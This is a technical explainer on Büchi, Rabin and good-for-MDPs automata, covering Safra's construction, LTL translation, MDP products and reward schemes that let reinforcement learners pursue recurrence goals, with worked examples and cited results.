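Deterministic automata can accept every omega-regular language if they have a richer acceptance condition, as Robert McNaughton proved in the 1960s for Muller conditions. For example, the Home and Away automaton is a deterministic automaton for FG a when {q_a} is the only set in its Muller condition. McNaughton's theorem also gives another way to complement a Büchi automaton, which is to convert it to a deterministic Muller automaton and then replace the sets listed in the Muller condition with all the sets that were not listed.

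*Buchi Determinization Made Tighter* (2014) notes that McNaughton's conversion was doubly exponential. In 1988 Shmuel Safra found one that produces a deterministic Rabin automaton with only 2^O(n log n) states. Mukund explains Safra's construction by repairing the subset construction in stages.

The first repair marks each state reached by a path that has visited an accepting state since the last reset. When every state in the current set has a mark, the automaton signals and resets. Infinitely many signals guarantee an accepting run, but this method rejects some words that the original automaton accepts. On a^ω, the set for the FG a automaton is {q₀, q₁} after every step, and q₀ never gets a mark because the only run that reaches it has never left it. The automaton therefore never signals, even though other runs are accepting.

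Safra's construction therefore gives the marked states a subset construction of their own. Its states are trees, and each node of a tree has a name and a set of states:

1. The root follows the ordinary subset construction.
2. If a node's set contains accepting states, the node gets a child that starts from just those states. All nodes then update their sets with the next letter.
3. If a state occurs in two separate branches, only the older branch keeps it. Any node other than the root whose set becomes empty disappears.
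4. If the children of a node together contain all of its states, then every path in that node has visited an accepting state since the last such event. The node turns green for that step, and its descendants disappear.

The automaton accepts if some name is missing from the tree only finitely often and the node with that name turns green infinitely often. This is a Rabin condition with one pair for each name.

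For the FG a automaton, the root has the set {q₀} after each b. The next a changes this to {q₀, q₁}, and a second a in a row creates a child with the set {q₁}. From the third a onwards, the child turns green at every step. A b empties the child's set, so the child disappears. If the b's eventually stop, one child remains forever and keeps turning green, so the automaton accepts. If they never stop, every child eventually disappears. A new child may reuse an old name, but that name is missing infinitely often, so the Rabin condition fails. The names are needed to distinguish a permanent child from an endless series of short-lived ones.

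Only four trees occur in this example, but the general bound is far higher. *Buchi Determinization Made Tighter* gives it as 12^n × n^(2n) states, which is 2,304 for n = 2 and 1,259,712 for n = 3. Later constructions improved on this bound. *From Nondeterministic Büchi and Streett Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2007) lets node names change over time, which reduces the number of states and yields a parity condition. Casares reports a bound of o((1.65n)^n) for Sven Schewe's construction, which uses Rabin conditions on transitions. For every n, some Büchi automaton with n states needs exactly as many states as this construction allows. No such exact result is known for conditions on states.

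### From temporal logic to automata

Designers usually write a specification as an LTL formula and use a program to translate it into an automaton. At each position in a word, some parts of the formula are true and others are false. In the original translation, which Kupferman describes, the states of the automaton are the possible combinations of true and false parts, and a run is a guess at the correct combination for every position.

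The transitions check that neighbouring guesses fit together. The letter must agree with the basic facts in the current guess, and X φ must be true now exactly if φ is true at the next position. ψ U φ must be true now exactly if φ is true now, or if ψ is true now and ψ U φ is true at the next position.

These local checks still allow a run in which ψ U φ is marked true at every position but φ is never true. To rule this out, the acceptance condition requires, for each subformula ψ U φ, that the run infinitely often visit a state where φ is true or ψ U φ is false. This is a generalized Büchi condition with one set for each "until", and the counting construction turns it into an ordinary one.

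For FG a, the parts that matter are a, G a and FG a. There are eight combinations of true and false, but only three can occur in an accepting run, because FG a must be true throughout and G a can't be true without a:

- a is false and G a is false.
- a is true and G a is false, so a b must still come.
- a is true and G a is true.

This automaton is close to the two-state one, with q₀ corresponding to G a being false and q₁ to G a being true. In the two-state automaton, a run may move to q₁ at any a after the last b. Here, G a must become true immediately after the last b, because keeping it false commits the run to another b that never comes, and the run then fails the acceptance condition. Every accepted word therefore has exactly one accepting run.

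A formula of length m has at most about m parts, so the number of combinations of parts is exponential in m. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) gives the size of the final Büchi automaton as O(m × 2^m). Exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, and the growth is doubly exponential for deterministic automata.

Kupferman shows how many states determinism can require, using a language of words made of n-bit blocks. A word is in the language if it contains a $ followed by a block that already occurred before the $. An LTL formula of length proportional to n² can express this. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which earlier block will return and store only that one. A deterministic automaton needs a different state for every possible set of earlier blocks, and there are 2^(2^n) such sets, which is more than four billion when n = 5. A deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize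 the language, so the large number of states comes from determinism alone, and a richer acceptance condition would not reduce it.

The obvious way to get a deterministic automaton from a formula is to build a Büchi automaton and then apply Safra's construction, which *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) still describes as notoriously difficult. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) avoids this by splitting the formula into parts that are easy to translate. The method produces deterministic Rabin automata, nondeterministic Büchi automata or limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which are deterministic once they enter the part with the accepting states. All three have the best possible size up to constants. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) does the same for limit-deterministic automata when formulas can also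 refer to the past.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata can recognize every omega-regular language, so they are as expressive as nondeterministic Büchi automata in general. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) credits the proof to Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis. The two-state automaton for FG a is limit-deterministic, since its only choice is when to leave q₀.

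## Running a Büchi automaton alongside an uncertain environment

An automaton accepts or rejects a whole infinite word, but a robot has to choose each action knowing only the part of the word produced so far. The product of the MDP and the automaton is an MDP whose states pair a room with an automaton state, so the robot can base its choices on both. If the automaton is deterministic, the product reduces the problem of returning to accepting states forever to the more familiar problem of reaching a certain set of states. The reduction works for a nondeterministic automaton only if the robot can make the automaton's choices without knowing the rest of the word.

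### The product

Take an MDP with states S, transition probabilities T and labels L, and a deterministic Büchi automaton with states Q, transition rule δ and accepting set F. In the construction that Hahn and colleagues used in 2018, the states of the product are the pairs (s, q). The agent has the same actions as before. When it takes action a in the pair (s, q), the environment moves at random as it would without the automaton, reaching each state s′ with probability T(s, a)(s′). The automaton meanwhile reads the label of s, the state the agent is leaving, and moves to δ(q, L(s)). Pairs with any other automaton state have probability 0. A pair (s, q) is accepting if q is in F.

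The three-room building and the Home and Away automaton have six pairs, of which the robot can reach four:

- (hall, Away) is the starting pair. The slow crossing leads to (charger, Away) with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to (hall, Away). The ramp leads to (charger, Away) with probability 0.9 and to (cellar, Away) with probability 0.1.
- (charger, Away) always leads to (hall, Home).
- (hall, Home) is the only accepting pair in reach. It offers the same two actions as (hall, Away), with the same results.
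- (cellar, Away) leads only to itself.

The automaton is one step behind the robot, since it moves to Home only as the robot leaves the charging room. This delay doesn't affect whether the visits go on forever.

### Where every policy settles

An end component of an MDP consists of a set of states and, for each of them, a non-empty set of permitted actions. An agent that takes only permitted actions can never leave the set, and it can reach every state in the set from every other.

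The product above has two end components. One consists of the three pairs that include the hall or the charger, and its only permitted action in the hall is the slow crossing, because the ramp may lead to the cellar. The other consists of (cellar, Away) alone.

Whatever policy the agent follows, with probability 1 it eventually stays inside one end component. Let C be the set of state-action pairs that occur infinitely often. C is not empty, because a finite MDP has only finitely many pairs. If C contains action a in state s, and this action leads to s′ with probability p > 0, then the agent has infinitely many chances to reach s′. It misses k chances in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows, so with probability 1 it reaches s′ infinitely often. The actions in C therefore never lead out of C. The states in C can also reach one another, since the agent travels between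 them infinitely often, so C is an end component.

The argument holds for any policy, including a random, memoryless or poor one. The robot that always takes the ramp also settles in an end component, the cellar.

An accepting end component is an end component that contains an accepting pair. An agent inside one can visit accepting pairs infinitely often with probability 1 by taking, in each state, a permitted action that begins a shortest route to an accepting pair. If the component has m states and p is the smallest positive transition probability in it, the agent reaches an accepting pair within m steps with probability at least pᵐ, wherever it starts. The probability of failing in k such stretches in a row is at most (1 − pᵐ)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. The same argument applies after each visit, so with probability 1 the agent always reaches another accepting pair.

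### From recurrence to reaching

These two facts give the central result about Büchi goals in finite MDPs: the maximum probability of satisfying the goal equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. No policy can do better, because a run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often settles, with probability 1, in an end component that contains an accepting pair. Once an agent reaches such a component, it can satisfy the goal with probability 1.

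As an example, suppose the building is behind a lobby with two doors. The east door leads to the hall with probability 0.8 and to the cellar with probability 0.2. The west door always leads to an annex, where the robot moves back and forth between two offices, neither of which has a charger. The product now has seven reachable pairs and three end components: the hall with the charger, the cellar and the annex. Only the first is accepting, and the robot can reach it only through the east door, so the best satisfaction probability is 0.8.

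To achieve it, the robot goes east and then always crosses the hall slowly. If it took the ramp once before switching to the slow crossing, the probability would fall to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The speed of the slow crossing doesn't matter, so the probability would still be 0.8 if each attempt succeeded with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5.

A positional policy on the product is enough. For reaching a set of states, there is always an optimal policy that is positional, and the shortest-route policy inside each accepting component is positional too. The combined policy can depend on the automaton state, so it may still use memory when viewed as a policy on the building alone, as the robot with two offices must.

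If T is known, a program can find the largest end components by repeatedly splitting the graph into strongly connected components and deleting every action that might leave its component, along with any state that has no actions left. It then computes the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, for example by linear programming. A learning agent isn't given T and can't do this, so it needs rewards that lead it to a policy achieving that probability.

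### Choices without foresight

Deterministic Büchi automata can't express FG p, so a method that covers every omega-regular goal has to allow nondeterminism or use a richer acceptance condition. When the automaton is nondeterministic, the agent makes the automaton's choices along with its own. An action in the product is a pair (a, q′), where a is an ordinary action and q′ is one of the states to which the automaton may move. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo et al., 2025) instead numbers the possible successors and has the agent pick a number, which needs fewer actions.

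The product can now fall short of the truth, so there are two values to compare for an MDP M and an automaton A:

PSem(M, A) = the supremum, over policies for M, of Pr(the word of labels is in the language of A)

PSyn(M, A) = the supremum, over policies for the product, of Pr(the run visits accepting states or transitions infinitely often)

The designer cares about the semantic satisfaction probability, PSem. The product of the environment and the automaton yields the syntactic satisfaction probability, PSyn, which never exceeds PSem because only accepted words have accepting runs. The two are equal for deterministic automata.

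The probability that the environment produces a word the automaton accepts can be 1 even when the best achievable probability of an accepting run, with choices made before future letters are known, is 0. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an automaton over {a, b} that must always guess the next letter. After each letter, it moves to a state that can read only a or to one that can read only b, and a wrong guess leaves the run stuck. The automaton accepts every infinite word, because each word has an accepting run on which all the guesses are right. But if the environment picks each letter by a fair coin flip, some guess will be wrong with probability 1.

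If a fair coin produces the letters, the semantic probability, PSem, is 1 because the automaton accepts every word. But the agent has to guess each toss in advance. It gets ten guesses right in a row with probability 1/1,024 and infinitely many in a row with probability 0, so PSyn is 0.

The gap can also be partial. Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova (2022), in *On Good-for-MDPs Automata*, use an automaton that accepts only two words, a^ω and ab^ω, and must commit to one of them when it reads the first letter. They combine it with a process that produces an a, followed by only a's with probability 1/3 or only b's with probability 2/3. The automaton's language contains both possible words, so PSem is 1. The agent has to commit before it knows which word the process will produce, so its best choice is ab^ω, and PSyn is 2/3.

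The problem is caused by the automaton, not the language. An automaton with a single accepting state and a loop for each letter also accepts every word, and it gives the correct value of 1 against the coin. Hahn, Perez and colleagues present a similar pair in *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata* for the goal "infinitely many g's or infinitely many b's". On the same random process, the nondeterministic automaton yields 0 and the deterministic one yields 1.

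A nondeterministic automaton is good for MDPs if PSyn(M, A) = PSem(M, A) for every finite MDP M. Schewe and colleagues show that checking Markov chains, which are MDPs with only one action in each state, is enough. An MDP always has an optimal policy with finite memory, and fixing that policy turns the MDP into a chain, leaving only the automaton's choices to resolve.

### The jump as a bet

In the two-state automaton for FG a, moving from q₀ to q₁ is also a guess, in this case that no further b will come. In the product, this move is an extra action, available whenever the automaton reads a in q₀. An agent can make this guess safely, unlike the guesses about a coin.

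Suppose a robot starts in a hall labelled b. From the hall, it stays put with probability 1/2 and moves to a waiting room or an office with probability 1/4 each. It always returns to the hall from the waiting room, and it never leaves the office. The waiting room and the office are both labelled a. The robot ends up in the office with probability 1, so PSem is 1.

An agent that jumps at the first *a* succeeds only half the time, because that *a* is as likely to come from the waiting room as from the office. An agent that jumps only in the office always succeeds, without foreseeing any letters, because it knows which room it is in and that no route leads from the office to a *b*.

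The same holds in every finite MDP, because the agent settles in an end component with probability 1. If b occurs in that component, it recurs forever, so the word violates FG a whenever the agent jumps. Otherwise, the agent can jump once it is inside the component, and it will never get stuck.

In an infinite process, there may be no moment when the jump is certain to succeed. Suppose each step k from the second onwards independently produces b with probability 1/k², and a otherwise. With probability 1, only finitely many b's occur. A jump after step n succeeds if no b follows, which has probability n/(n + 1). This probability is 0.9 after nine steps and 0.99 after ninety-nine, and it keeps rising but never reaches 1.

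The argument extends to all omega-regular goals, because every omega-regular language has a deterministic Rabin automaton, which can be converted into a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. In their paper on alternating automata, Hahn and colleagues do this by making k + 1 copies of a Rabin automaton with k pairs. The run starts in copy 0, which has no accepting states, and can jump once, to any copy from 1 to k. In copy i, the run gets stuck if it leaves a state that pair i allows only finitely often, and the accepting states are those that pair i requires infinitely often. An agent that has settled in an end component can tell which states will recur there, and so which copy to choose.

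Both of these automata are limit-deterministic, since they make no choices after the jump. Moshe Vardi noted in 1985 that a limited form of nondeterminism is enough for checking probabilistic systems, and Courcoubetis and Yannakakis later built on this work. But limit-determinism does not guarantee the right value. The automaton for a^ω and ab^ω is also limit-deterministic, and it fails because it makes the agent jump on the first letter instead of letting it wait, as a suitable automaton must.

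### Subset, breakpoint and slim constructions

A standard construction turns any Büchi automaton into a suitable limit-deterministic one. Hahn and colleagues describe it in their 2019 paper, with marks on transitions:

1. The initial part is the ordinary subset construction, without accepting transitions.
2. At any step the agent can jump. It chooses a non-empty subset of the states that the original automaton could reach with the current letter, and the final part starts from this subset.
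3. The final part is the breakpoint construction, which uses the same marks and resets as the first repair on the way to Safra's construction. It tracks a pair (S, R), where S is the current set, starting from the chosen subset, and R contains the marked states in it. When R would become equal to S, the construction makes an accepting transition and empties R.

The subset the agent jumps to can determine whether the run succeeds. For FG a, with the loop at q₁ as the accepting transition, a run that jumps to {q₀, q₁} fails even if only a's follow, because q₀ never enters R. This is the same problem that made Safra's construction necessary. If the agent jumps to {q₁} alone, every a that follows gives an accepting transition.

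The drawback is the number of options. If the original automaton could be in any of ten states, the agent has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 subsets to choose from. Hahn and colleagues therefore propose slim automata, which have at most two successors for each state and letter. A slim automaton uses only the pairs (S, R), starting with R empty. At each letter, the agent can make the ordinary breakpoint move or a promotion. A promotion replaces S with the updated R, then empties R. It counts as an accepting transition and is available only if the updated R is not empty.

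For FG a, the slim automaton has four states:

| State (S, R) | On b | On a, ordinary move | On a, promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({q₀}, ∅), initial | ({q₀}, ∅) | ({q₀, q₁}, ∅) | not available |
| ({q₀, q₁}, ∅) | ({q₀}, ∅) | ({q₀, q₁}, {q₁}) | ({q₁}, ∅), accepting |
| ({q₀, q₁}, {q₁}) | ({q₀}, ∅) | ({q₀, q₁}, {q₁}) | ({q₁}, ∅), accepting |
| ({q₁}, ∅) | stuck | ({q₁}, ∅), accepting | ({q₁}, ∅), accepting |

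The agent can promote only after two a's in a row, so it has fewer chances to do so too early than with the two-state automaton. This can affect training.

A slim automaton accepts no words that the original rejects. Between two of its accepting transitions, every state it keeps in S is reached by a path that uses an accepting transition of the original. On an accepting run, these paths join into infinite trees in which each node has finitely many children. By Kőnig's lemma, such a tree has an infinite branch, which is an accepting run of the original automaton.

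If the original automaton has n states, the slim automaton has up to 3ⁿ, because each original state is outside S, in S only, or in both S and R. Some exponential growth is unavoidable, since Schewe and colleagues construct automata with n + 2 states for which every equivalent good-for-MDPs automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states. But good-for-MDPs automata can be far smaller than deterministic ones. *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata* (2023) describes a family with n + 2 states for which deterministic Büchi automata need at least 2ⁿ/(n + 2). Schewe and colleagues give a stronger bound of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which for n = 10 means 12 states compared with at least 512.

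In the worst case, an automaton built from an LTL formula is doubly exponential in the formula's size, the same as for deterministic automata. Weinhuber and colleagues avoid one of the two exponentials for formulas GF φ in which a finite stretch of the word is enough to confirm φ. One of their examples is GF(a ∧ Xⁿ b), which requires that, infinitely often, an a is followed by a b exactly n steps later. A deterministic automaton has to record which of the last n letters included an a. Their automaton tracks only one a at a time, and the agent can abandon that a and start again at any letter.

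Giving up only delays the agent. In an end component where the pattern can occur, the pattern has a fixed positive chance of occurring each time the agent passes a certain state, so an agent that starts following it at that state succeeds infinitely often with probability 1. For n = 10, this automaton has 11 states. The one from Owl, a widely used translation tool, has 1,024 even after Weinhuber and colleagues apply their general method for removing states. That method does help with other formulas, such as one about acknowledging messages within eight steps, for which it shrinks Owl's automaton from 261 states to 21.

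### Simulation and the test on random formulas

Existing general-purpose programs are good at producing small Büchi automata, but they aren't designed to give them the good-for-MDPs property. Hahn and colleagues use simulation to check whether an automaton has it anyway.

Simulation is a game on two automata, A and B. In each round, a player called the spoiler chooses a letter and a transition for it in B, and a player called the duplicator answers with a transition for the same letter in A. The duplicator wins if the run in A is accepting or the run in B is not. A simulates B if the duplicator has a strategy that always wins.

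Suppose A simulates B, both accept the same language, and B is good for MDPs. Then A is good for MDPs too. The agent can keep track of a run of B while it acts, choosing B's transitions by an optimal policy. The duplicator's strategy translates each transition into one for A, using only what has already happened. Every accepting run of B becomes an accepting run of A, so PSyn for A is at least PSyn for B, which equals PSem. Since PSyn cannot exceed PSem, PSyn for A also equals PSem.

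Hahn and colleagues use the same method to prove that slim automata are suitable. The spoiler plays on the limit-deterministic automaton and the duplicator plays on the slim one. The duplicator makes ordinary moves until the spoiler has jumped. After that, it promotes whenever the promoted set still contains all the states in the spoiler's S.

Some good-for-MDPs automata fail this test. For GF a ∨ GF b, Hahn and colleagues give an automaton that has to choose which of the two letters to watch for. The spoiler can wait for the choice and then play only the other letter. In a finite MDP, the environment doesn't react to the choice, and the agent can wait to choose until it has settled in an end component and seen which letter recurs there. They therefore define a weaker test in which the spoiler must announce, once, that its run has reached an accepting end component, and give some information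 about which transitions will recur. Passing this weaker test also guarantees that an automaton is good for MDPs.

They tried both tests on 1,000 random LTL formulas with four atomic propositions each, which they generated and translated with Spot. The results were:

- 315 automata were deterministic, so they needed no test.
- 115 others passed: 103 by ordinary simulation, 11 when the spoiler had to name one recurring accepting transition, and 1 when the duplicator could also update this information during the game.
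- 501 did not pass.
- 69 reached the ten-minute time limit.

Of the 1,000 automata, 430 were usable without any conversion, but these included only 115 of the 685 nondeterministic ones, or 17 percent. This result only weakly supports the paper's remark that the property is "quite frequent" in such automata. The true share may well be higher, since failing the test does not show that an automaton is unsuitable.

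Among the 115, Spot's automata had 15 states on average, compared with 46 for the limit-deterministic automata from Owl. A few very large automata from Owl account for most of that difference. Spot's automaton was smaller in only 28 cases, and the average ratio between the two sizes was close to 1.

### Deciding the property

Schewe and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard, which makes a polynomial-time method very unlikely. They give an exact procedure that takes exponential time. For an automaton with n states, its running time is polynomial in n! or the size of the alphabet, whichever is larger. Finding the smallest automaton that is good for MDPs is also PSPACE-hard, even if the question is only whether two states are enough.

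The procedure relies on the fact that if an automaton gives too low a value on some finite MDP, it also does so on some Markov chain where the true value is exactly 1. Whether the value is 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, so the procedure can ignore their probabilities. When the automaton is unsuitable, the procedure constructs a chain that proves it.

A nondeterministic automaton is semantically deterministic if all the options at each choice lead to states that accept the same language. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz, 2023) proves that every semantically deterministic Büchi automaton is good for MDPs. The converse fails. The FG a automaton is good for MDPs, but it can choose between q₀, which accepts every word with finitely many b's, and q₁, which accepts only a^ω. No semantically deterministic Büchi automaton can express FG a, because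 these automata recognize only the languages that deterministic Büchi automata do.

The same limit applies to history-deterministic Büchi automata, whose choices must work even against an opponent who picks each letter after seeing the previous choice. Against the FG *a* automaton, the opponent plays *a* until the agent jumps, then plays *b* once and *a* forever after. The word satisfies FG *a* because it has only one *b*, but the run is stuck and cannot accept it.

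Henzinger, Prakash and Thejaswini (2025) show in *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* that an agent's success can depend on whether its opponent can react to its choices. In one of their automata, the agent guesses the next letter, and a single correct guess is enough for acceptance. An opponent who sees each guess before choosing the letter can make every guess wrong, but if the opponent has to fix the whole word in advance, an agent that guesses at random succeeds with probability 1.

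Chance in an MDP does not react to the agent, but an environment with uncertain probabilities can act as an opponent that does. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each transition probability is known only to within an interval, and an adversary picks the value at every step. Such intervals arise when probabilities are estimated from limited data. If every possible transition has a lower bound above 0, good-for-MDPs automata still give the correct value. If some intervals include 0, the adversary can switch those transitions on and off, and the model needs a deterministic or history-deterministic automaton, usually with a parity condition.

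Suppose a robot in a room labelled a moves at each step, with probability p, to a room labelled b, from which it comes straight back. The goal is FG a ∨ GF b, which every word over {a, b} satisfies, but the automaton requires the agent to jump to either a part for FG a or a part for GF b. If p lies between 0.05 and 0.1, b is certain to recur, so the agent succeeds with probability 1 by jumping to the part for GF b. If p lies between 0 and 0.1, the adversary waits for the jump, then sets p to 0 if the agent chose the part for GF b and to 0.1 if it chose the part for FG a. The agent then fails with probability 1, even though every word satisfies the goal.

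## Why recurrence suits the goals of learning agents

A designer could leave automata out altogether and simply pay a robot for each visit to its charger. The case for using recurrence as the goal instead rests on four claims:

- Many tasks have no last step.
- The right action often depends on what has already happened, and an automaton state can record that.
- In these tasks, it matters that the behaviour never stops recurring, and not how often it occurs.
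- An acceptance condition with one set of good states is easier to turn into rewards than a condition that also has bad states.

The claims about endless tasks and memory hold widely, but they also support other methods. The claim about frequency is true of only some tasks. The claim about rewards needs a correction that took researchers several years to find.

### Tasks with no last step

Patrolling a site and answering calls are endless tasks in the sense that there is no step at which they are complete. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave learning agents two such tasks. One agent had to visit regions A and B of a grid infinitely often while avoiding region C, written GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G ¬C. Another controlled the traffic lights at two intersections. The queues on two of the roads eventually had to stay at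 30 cars or fewer, and those on two cross streets had to fall to 10 or fewer infinitely often. Each time the second light turned in favour of its cross street, it had to stay that way for at least three steps of 15 seconds to give pedestrians time to cross.

A finite-horizon goal reflects the fact that every real robot and traffic light eventually stops working, but a known last step distorts behaviour just before it. Suppose the robot in the three-room building should maximise its expected number of returns to its charger before a fixed last step. Working backwards from the end shows that, when in the hall, it should take the ramp with 1, 3, 5 or 7 steps left and cross slowly at all other times. With one step left, the ramp offers a 0.9 chance of another return, and a fall into the cellar no longer loses any future returns.

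With more than seven steps left, the best action in the hall is the same as in the endless task. An infinite horizon is a reasonable approximation when the end is far away or unknown, and it means the designer doesn't have to set a deadline, near which reckless actions would become optimal.

### Memory for what has already happened

On the 25-cell grid, the best move from a cell depends on whether the agent still has to visit A or B. The policy that Sadigh and colleagues trained sometimes moves in different directions from the same cell, depending on the automaton state. The product of the grid and the automaton has 150 states. In the traffic task, 320 environment states and 37 automaton states make 11,840 pairs.

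The agent can reuse what it learns about the environment across automaton states. A move from a given cell is equally likely to succeed whichever region the agent visited last, so the learner that Sadigh and colleagues used pools its observations from all pairs of environment and automaton states that share an environment state. It still needs a separate value for each pair.

This is an argument for automata in general more than for the Büchi condition. Reward machines, which Kazemi and colleagues describe as reward functions in the form of automata over past events, provide the same kind of memory. That memory is also finite, so if the number of parcels in a warehouse can grow without limit, no such automaton can check that a robot there has never handed out more parcels than it has taken in.

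### Certainty before frequency

The strongest reason to prefer recurrence to ordinary rewards is that maximizing average reward can favor a policy that risks never accepting. Hahn and colleagues compare a steady policy, which accepts on every tenth step, with a gamble that has an even chance of accepting on every step or never accepting. The gamble has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.1, but the steady policy satisfies the Büchi condition with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the gamble.

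Even if the gamble succeeded in only 11 percent of runs, an agent maximising average reward would choose it, since 0.11 is still more than 0.1. The high frequency in the successful runs outweighs the failure in all the others.

The right ranking depends on the task. If a robot has to keep a patient supplied with medicine, extra deliveries in some runs can't make up for a run in which deliveries stop. The owner of 1,000 vending machines, each of which earns a fixed sum per sale, would sensibly choose the gamble. Recurrence also ignores frequency, so the steady policy would still have a satisfaction probability of 1 if it accepted only once every 10,000 steps, which is probably too rare for a patrol.

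The two measures agree when the agent can never leave a target state once it has reached one. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, point out that the average reward for being in a target state then equals the probability of reaching one. Every successful run has a long-run average of 1, and every other run has an average of 0. The measures conflict only when successful runs can collect reward at different rates, so a reward scheme that represents recurrence has to remove the effect of those rates.

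### The first attempt, with Rabin conditions

Sadigh and colleagues wanted a method for every LTL goal, so they used deterministic Rabin automata. They defined a separate reward function for each Rabin pair, with a fixed positive reward in the set that must recur, a fixed negative reward in the set that must eventually stop occurring, and 0 elsewhere. The learner trains once for each pair. One can then find which policies succeed with probability 1 by examining the strongly connected components of the Markov chain that each policy produces.

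According to their main theorem, if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, then for at least one pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1, any policy that maximises the discounted return is supposed to do so too. They left open what happens when no policy can reach probability 1.

The experiments revealed no problems, but both used automata with only one Rabin pair. On the grid, with rewards of 500 and −500 and a discount factor of 0.98, the learner found a satisfying policy in 600 trials of 200 steps each. In the traffic task, a controller computed from an inaccurate model failed to meet the goal, but often met it after further learning on the true dynamics.

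### A goal with two ways to succeed

Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem in 2018 with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells carry the labels g₀ and g₁, one each, and the diagonally opposite cell carries the label b. In any cell, the agent can rest, or it can go, which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The goal is

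[(FG g₀) ∨ (FG g₁)] ∧ G ¬b

The agent must eventually stay forever in cells labelled g₀, or forever in cells labelled g₁, and must never enter b. It only needs to move once and then stay put. Either neighbouring cell works, so the satisfaction probability is 1.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁, and a learner trained on either pair gets reward for only one of the two cells. Suppose its target is in the same row as the start. It reaches the target on the first move with probability p. With probability 1 − p it lands in the other good cell, where resting would satisfy the goal but earn no positive reward, so it goes again. That move returns it to the start with probability 1 − p and takes it to b with probability p. If x is its chance of reaching the target from the start, then

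x = p + (1 − p) × (1 − p) × x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p)

For the pair whose target is in the same column, the same reasoning gives 1/(1 + p). The two learners each succeed with probability 2/3 at p = 0.5, and with probabilities of about 0.91 and 0.53 at p = 0.9. Neither probability reaches 1 for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

The mistake lies in Sadigh and colleagues' unproved proposition that a policy succeeds with probability 1 only if the same pair is satisfied wherever the policy may settle. On the four-cell grid, however, the successful policy may settle in either neighbour, and each satisfies a different pair.

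A suitable limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids this because the agent can choose during the run. The agent moves once, sees which cell it has reached, and then jumps to the part of the automaton for that cell's label. Both parts have accepting transitions, so a single reward function covers both ways of succeeding.

### Counting accepting visits

Switching to a Büchi condition isn't enough. The other counterexample of Hahn and colleagues uses the goal G ¬b ∧ GF g, which a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, and the obvious reward of 1 for every accepting transition. From the starting state, a safe action leads to a route on which the agent takes an accepting transition every second step forever. A risky action leads with probability p to a cell where the agent can take an accepting transition every step, and otherwise to b, which permanently violates the goal.

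The safe route has an average reward of 1/2 and a satisfaction probability of 1. For the risky route, both values are p. When p is greater than 1/2, average reward favours the risky action, and so does discounted reward if the discount factor is close enough to 1. At p = 0.9, the learner gives up certain success and accepts a 10 percent risk of failure. This is the same choice between the gamble and the steady policy as before, but in a product that a learner would actually encounter.

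No fixed penalty for violating the goal is large enough to solve this problem for every p, and the learner doesn't know p in advance. If the agent loses R on every step after entering b, the risky action has an average reward of p − (1 − p)R. The safe action has a higher average reward if R is greater than (p − 1/2)/(1 − p), which is 4 for p = 0.9, 49 for p = 0.99 and 499 for p = 0.999.

A Büchi goal therefore needs a reward scheme that values a long successful run equally whether its accepting transitions are rare or frequent. One such scheme ends the run with a small probability at each accepting transition and gives a reward only when the run ends this way. With this scheme, the learner of Hahn and colleagues reached a satisfaction probability of 1 on both counterexamples and on Sadigh's original grid.

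### Why Rabin conditions resist rewards

The four-cell grid did not rule out a cleverer reward that works directly on a Rabin automaton. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved that no such reward works in general. Their result covers rewards that depend only on the automaton's transitions and some adjustable parameters, and that rank policies by satisfaction probability. It applies to discounted and average reward, and to any other objective for which a random mixture of optimal positional policies is also optimal.

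For example, suppose a robot chooses at each step whether to be in room a or room b, and its goal is FG a ∨ FG b, which means eventually staying in one room forever. The Home and Away automaton, which remembers only the last letter, can express this goal with two Rabin pairs. Always choosing a and always choosing b both succeed with probability 1, so a faithful reward must give both policies the highest value. Both actions are then optimal in both rooms, so a robot that chooses by tossing a coin at every step also gets the highest value, even though it fails the goal because it visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1.

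With a Büchi condition, mixing does no such harm. If two sets of recurring states each contain an accepting state, so does their union, and if neither contains one, neither does their union. Hahn and colleagues show that a deterministic automaton can have a faithful reward of this kind only if accepted and rejected sets both have this property:

| Condition | Union of accepted sets | Union of rejected sets | Direct reward possible |
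|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | accepted | rejected | yes |
| Co-Büchi | accepted | rejected | yes |
| Parity | accepted | rejected | yes |
| Generalized Büchi | accepted | sometimes accepted | no |
| Rabin | sometimes rejected | rejected | no |

Co-Büchi and parity conditions also have bad states, so bad states alone do not prevent a deterministic memoryless policy from being optimal. A generalized Büchi condition has only good sets, yet it can require memory or randomization. For example, suppose an agent chooses a or b at each step and its goal is GF a ∧ GF b. Always choosing a and always choosing b each satisfy the goal with probability 0, but choosing by coin flip at each step satisfies it with probability 1.

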